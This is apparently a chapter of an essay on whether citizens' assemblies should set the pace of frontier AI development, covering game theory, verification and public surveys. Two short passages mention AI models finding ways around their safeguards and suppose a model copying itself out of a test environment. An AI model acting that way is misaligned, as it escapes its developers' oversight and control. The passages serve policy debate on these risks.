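The other measurements also concern participants. Two of OpenAI's grant teams found that people became more likely to think the public could help guide AI after joining a session. In Meta's 2023 forum, participants' views of AI became more positive, according to Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024). Anthis and colleagues asked people how satisfied they were with processes they had just been through. Good experiences among a few thousand participants can do little directly to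 raise the confidence of more than a billion users.

A company with that many users could run the missing experiment cheaply. It could tell one random sample of users that members of the public had helped write its chatbot's rules, tell a second which proposals it had rejected and why, and tell a third nothing. It could then ask all three groups how much they trust the company and accept the rules. If trust rose just as much when the company left out the rejections, the critics would have good reason to worry.

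## Should citizens decide how fast the most advanced AI is developed?

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Elon Musk, who runs the competing company SpaceXAI, replied "Dario is right". The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). By then, AI models had begun to find ways around their safeguards, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had urged the US government to back an international slowdown.

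President Trump then brought the companies to the White House, where six of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a deliberately light-touch, one-page document that lets the industry police itself, with outside evaluators and independent board oversight.

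At the end of November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The delay was at least six weeks, and no accident had prompted it. Amodei called this very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

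### Whose decision is it?

A company needs more authority to continue developing a model than to stop. Anthropic needed nobody's permission to wait, because a company is free not to train a model, just as a utility is free not to build a reactor. Waiting exposed nobody to a new danger from Anthropic. Patients who might benefit from the model may get it six weeks later, but nobody had promised it to them by a certain date. If a company continues and its model helps someone make a biological weapon, the victims will include people who have never used AI.

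This changes if the companies agree on a common pace, because customers can no longer get the benefits sooner from a competitor. Amodei wanted the US government to help the companies coordinate and to exempt them from antitrust law while they did. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country should not write the rules for such an important technology (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Gomez has an interest in the matter because Cohere is a smaller competitor that might have to follow those rules, but his argument applies equally to people who don't own an AI company.

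*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests that legislators take over some of these decisions. It outlines risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, and limits on the pace of frontier AI, including a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. But Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, which leaves that judgment to Anthropic.

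An earlier proposal would have given the public more power. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would stay in place until there was both broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among its many signatories.

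The second condition resembles a municipality's veto over a waste store, except that the statement does not specify who would hold that veto. Buy-in might mean a majority in a worldwide poll, a majority in every country, or an act of Congress. People can also agree to something without having had any say in it, so a company could win their buy-in with cheap products and good advertising.

### A stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma?

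Hélène Landemore, whose defence of democracy drew on the Hong-Page theorem, and Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's digital minister when it held its deliberation on AI and false information, propose a global citizens' assembly independent of governments and AI companies. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) argues that such an assembly could slow the AI race.

AI companies cannot simply agree to slow down, because American companies compete with each other and the United States competes with China. The companies and American officials use the competition with China as a reason not to regulate the competition among American companies.

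People often describe such races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Landemore and Tang think both races are closer to a stag hunt, a game named after a parable by Rousseau. If every hunter stays at his post, the party catches a stag that feeds everyone for days. If one leaves to chase a hare, he gets a small but certain meal, and the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather share the stag, so he leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay.

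The table compares the two games with invented numbers. Higher numbers are better for you.

| What happens | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| You and your rival both slow down | 4 | 4 |
| You race, your rival slows down | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| You slow down, your rival races | 0 | 0 |

If your rival races, you should race in either game, because 1 is better than 0. The games differ when your rival slows down. In the stag hunt you then do better by slowing down too, so it is enough to trust your rival. If p is the probability that your rival slows down, you should do the same when

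4p > 3p + (1 − p), which means p > 1/2.

Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance rather than coercion. Assurance requires both a way to verify what each side is doing and a witness whom all sides believe.

The argument depends on how much a lead is worth. If a lead is worth L instead of 3, you should slow down only when p > 1/(5 − L). At L = 3.9, you would have to be 91 percent sure that your rival will slow down. Above 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and you gain more by overtaking your rival even if you have proof that it has slowed down.

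Landemore and Tang believe that a shared slowdown is better than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the country that holds it. This is reasonable for someone who thinks that rushed AI could well be catastrophic. But an official who thinks the danger is small, and that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others for decades, will prefer the lead. Governments do not publish how they weigh these outcomes, but the White House accord looks more like the work of officials who prefer the lead.

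The answer may also depend on how long the slowdown lasts. Huamani and Chan report Amodei's view that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer, which describes a stag hunt. A slowdown of many years gives anyone who cheats more time to build a lead, but Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that only a slowdown that long would make the risk very small. Since America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. If he is right, the slowdowns long enough to make AI safe are the ones most likely to be prisoner's dilemmas.

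Verification can help even then, because the two sides make the choice repeatedly. A country that is quickly caught cheating gets 5 once, then 1 in every later round because its rival starts racing too. It could have had 4 every round by not cheating. But this fails if the cheating country gains a decisive lead before anyone notices. A penalty for cheating would also work if it were large enough to reduce the 5 to less than 4. Both remedies need somebody who can retaliate or punish, which a citizens' assembly cannot do.

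### What would the witness do?

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Landemore and Tang reply that evaluators engaged by the companies and applying risk thresholds the companies chose cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. This seems right, but it does not lead directly to a citizens' assembly, because reassuring rivals requires someone to find out what the companies are doing and someone to decide what they may do.

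A citizens' assembly adds little to checking whether countries obey a limit on AI. A hundred people chosen at random cannot tell whether a data centre is secretly training a forbidden model, so they would rely on inspectors, and China would still have to decide whether to believe those inspectors. Amodei compares a limit on AI to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union checked those treaties without a neutral observer, using satellites and, from 1988, inspections of each other's bases.

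An assembly has more to offer on the second part. Rousseau's hunters have only one stag to catch, but companies and governments could agree on many different speeds, and each would prefer the one that suits it. If a body that none of them controls recommended a particular limit, they might settle on it for lack of a better candidate. Landemore makes a similar argument for a global AI constitution in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay published a month earlier. The constitution would give a coalition of countries something concrete to coordinate around. Helping the parties settle on a limit is a more plausible role for an assembly than acting as a witness, though it works only if they already want to agree.

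### The 2021 Global Assembly

The closest precedent is the Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis, which civil society groups held around the UN climate conference in Glasgow in 2021. The organisers picked 100 locations by a lottery that favoured densely populated places. Organisations near each location then approached people in the street or at home, and a second lottery, with the usual quotas, chose among those willing to take part. The 100 members met online for about 68 hours over eleven weeks. Local hosts translated for them and helped with poor internet connections.

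An assembly of 100 people that mirrors the world's population would include about 18 people from China, 18 from India and four from the United States. This represents the world's population fairly, but the US government would not easily trust such an assembly's findings.

Foundations and the Scottish government helped to pay, and meeting online avoided travel costs. A standing assembly on AI would need more money. France budgeted more than €5 million for its climate convention, even though the 150 members lived in one country and spoke one language. Ten times that would still be only about 0.2 percent of the $30 billion that OpenAI was reportedly seeking from investors in September 2026, so cost is a weak objection.

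The greater problem was a lack of influence. The members presented a declaration in Glasgow, but the negotiators did not have to respond to it, and there is little sign that it changed their agreement. Early in 2024, Landemore wrote about plans to launch a permanent global assembly at a UN summit that September and urged that it address climate and AI. The governments at the summit did not create one.

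### Too slow and too open?

Anthropic's minimum delay was shorter than the Global Assembly's eleven weeks of meetings, which also took months to prepare. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, had already argued for involving citizens chosen by lot. Landemore now fears there may not be time for a full global process, so she proposes three stages. First, the AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and produce a draft within months. In the second stage, participants would discuss the draft with one another online. National assemblies, referendums and finally a global assembly would then revise it over several years.

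The first stage is fast because it leaves out the lottery, the briefings and the discussion, which are most of what makes an assembly better than a poll. Landemore accepts that this stage's legitimacy would be limited, but points out that men alone wrote most early democratic constitutions and that later generations corrected the exclusion. That precedent is not very reassuring, because American women waited 133 years for the constitution to guarantee them the vote, and Landemore's reason for starting with chatbots is that AI may leave us very little time.

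DemNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, suggests that deliberation may usefully slow things down just enough for decisions to be legitimate and safe. But deliberation slows development only if companies wait for the result, and the assembly is itself meant to get them to wait. A legislature could solve this by forbidding certain training runs until an assembly has reported.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because people judging whether a company should train its next model may need to know what its unreleased models can do, which may include breaking into a power grid or making a virus more dangerous. Courts sometimes show juries secret evidence, but American officials would be very unlikely to show it to an assembly with 18 Chinese members, and Chinese officials would be just as reluctant to share theirs.

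An assembly could often decide without these details. The Cambridge board set precautions for genetic research without settling the biologists' dispute. Similarly, an assembly on AI could decide that no company may train a larger model until independent testers have tried and failed to get the current one to help a novice make a pathogen. Its members could decide this without learning how to make the pathogen, but they would need to trust the testers, which again raises the problem of who employs them.

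### Capture and enforcement

If a hundred ordinary people had power over frontier AI, companies and intelligence services would have good reason to try to influence them. A lot of money is at stake. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked plans for selling shares to the public describe a path to a value of more than $2 trillion. Choosing members by lottery prevents anyone from bribing them before the draw, but not afterwards, and members from authoritarian countries would still have to return home, where their governments could pressure them.

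Organisers can also steer an assembly without bribing anyone, by choosing the question and the expert witnesses. Many of the leading experts on frontier AI are current or former employees of the companies that build it, and many of the rest have campaigned for one side for years. The usual safeguards are to let opposing sides nominate witnesses, let members call others, and publish everything the members read. These work fairly well for a national assembly with a cooperative government, but nobody has tested them against opponents as rich as the AI companies.

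Landemore's first stage is more exposed, because the companies' own models would ask the questions and summarise the answers. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that found 25 leading models often had more extreme values than the average person in the 88 countries covered by a global survey. She suggests having several models debate the draft so that outsiders could see where the models disagreed, but admits that a few companies would control them all. As another safeguard, she proposes that the UN convene the final assembly.

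She also accepts that no court could enforce the result. Her model is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Many signatories violate it, but campaigners and governments have cited it for decades. Countries that refused to take part could lose their place in joint safety research or their access to computing power and chips.

The threat to withhold chips would work best against small countries. The United States has little to fear from it, because it designs the leading AI chips and already restricts their sale to China. China has already lost much of its access and has kept developing AI. The two countries whose race the assembly is meant to slow are therefore the hardest for it to punish. The survey experiments also showed that assemblies do little to reconcile losers to a decision, and a company told to stop training a model worth billions would be angrier than most.

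### The claim of elected governments

The elected government of the United States chose to press ahead. Voters who dislike that choice can vote against the president's party, but nobody can vote out a member of an assembly. It would be strange for 100 people chosen by lot, 96 of them from other countries, to overrule Congress on American industrial policy.

The White House accord is a poor example of democratic control, however, because Congress did not vote on it and it leaves the companies to police themselves. The American government also answers only to the roughly 4 percent of the world's people who live in the United States. Someone in Lagos who loses a job to an American model, or dies in a pandemic that such a model helped cause, is as affected as anyone in Ohio. The all-affected principle would give that person a say, and even its critics would usually grant them a right to be heard.

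A national assembly would avoid much of this conflict if it reported to a legislature, as Ireland's did before the abortion referendum. Congress could ask such an assembly how much risk Americans are willing to bear for faster progress, then write its own law. A global assembly has a weaker claim to make the decision, but it still has a good claim to a response, since it would speak for billions of people whom neither the American nor the Chinese government represents.

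### Leaving the emergency to specialists

Deciding how fast to develop AI involves several tasks, and citizens are much better suited to some than to others. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) distinguishes four such tasks.

| Task | Who should do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Set values and acceptable risk | Assembly | The question is what society wants, and there is time to discuss it |
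| Diagnose a technical incident | Specialists | It needs speed, expertise and sometimes secrecy |
| Respond to an emergency | Officials, within limits an assembly helped to set | There is no time to deliberate, but power still needs limits |
| Review what officials did | Assembly | The question is whether they kept to the agreed norms |

This answers the objection about speed better than Landemore's chatbots do, because the assembly meets before and after an emergency. If a model copied itself out of a company's test environment, engineers would work out how. A regulator could halt the company's training runs for, say, up to 30 days under a rule written the year before. An assembly would later examine whether the halt was justified.

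The division is less clean than the table suggests. An assembly might rule that no company may train a model with more than a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but nobody knows how to measure that chance. Specialists would have to decide how much evidence is enough, just as the pathologists did with the rat livers, and their caution or optimism would determine how fast development went. The assembly should therefore say which mistake is worse, stopping a safe model or allowing a dangerous one. It would also have to meet again as the technology changed, since rules written in 2026 may not fit the models of 2028.

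An assembly also cannot hold anyone to account afterwards if people lose control of AI altogether. Later review works for a leak or a needless shutdown, and officials who expect a review may take more care. But protection against the worst risks depends almost entirely on limits set beforehand. These limits need the force of law, which only a government can give them.

### What do people say they want?

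For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, they showed people pairs of proposals for regulating AI and randomly varied the proposals' features to find out which ones influenced people's choices. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Everyone compared three pairs about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare.

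Safety mattered most to people, who chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but these differences were about a quarter as large. The table shows what people preferred in each country.

| | Aim | Who writes the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
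| China | No clear preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

The last column is discouraging for anyone planning a global assembly. People in five countries wanted international rules, but people in the United States and China, which lead AI development, did not. Americans also preferred safety to innovation and government rules to self-regulation, which gives little support to the White House accord.

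The experiment did not ask how fast frontier AI should be developed. Someone can want strict safety rules for police software and still want the next model as soon as possible. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, notes that polls indicate only broadly how the public judges different proposals.

The experiment also does not show that people want to take part, because respondents could choose rules written by government authorities or technology firms, but not by citizens. Some may prefer government regulation because it spares them the trouble, as Hibbing and Theiss-Morse would expect, just as people who want the government to inspect restaurants do not usually want to inspect kitchens themselves. Others may have wanted a citizens' assembly and picked the government as the closest option.

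A small change to the experiment could separate these groups. Lundgren and Tallberg could add a citizens' assembly as a third option for who writes the rules, then ask respondents whether they would give up several weekends to sit on one. If the Dutch experiments with citizen forums are a guide, many people would want an assembly to write the rules but would decline to serve on it.
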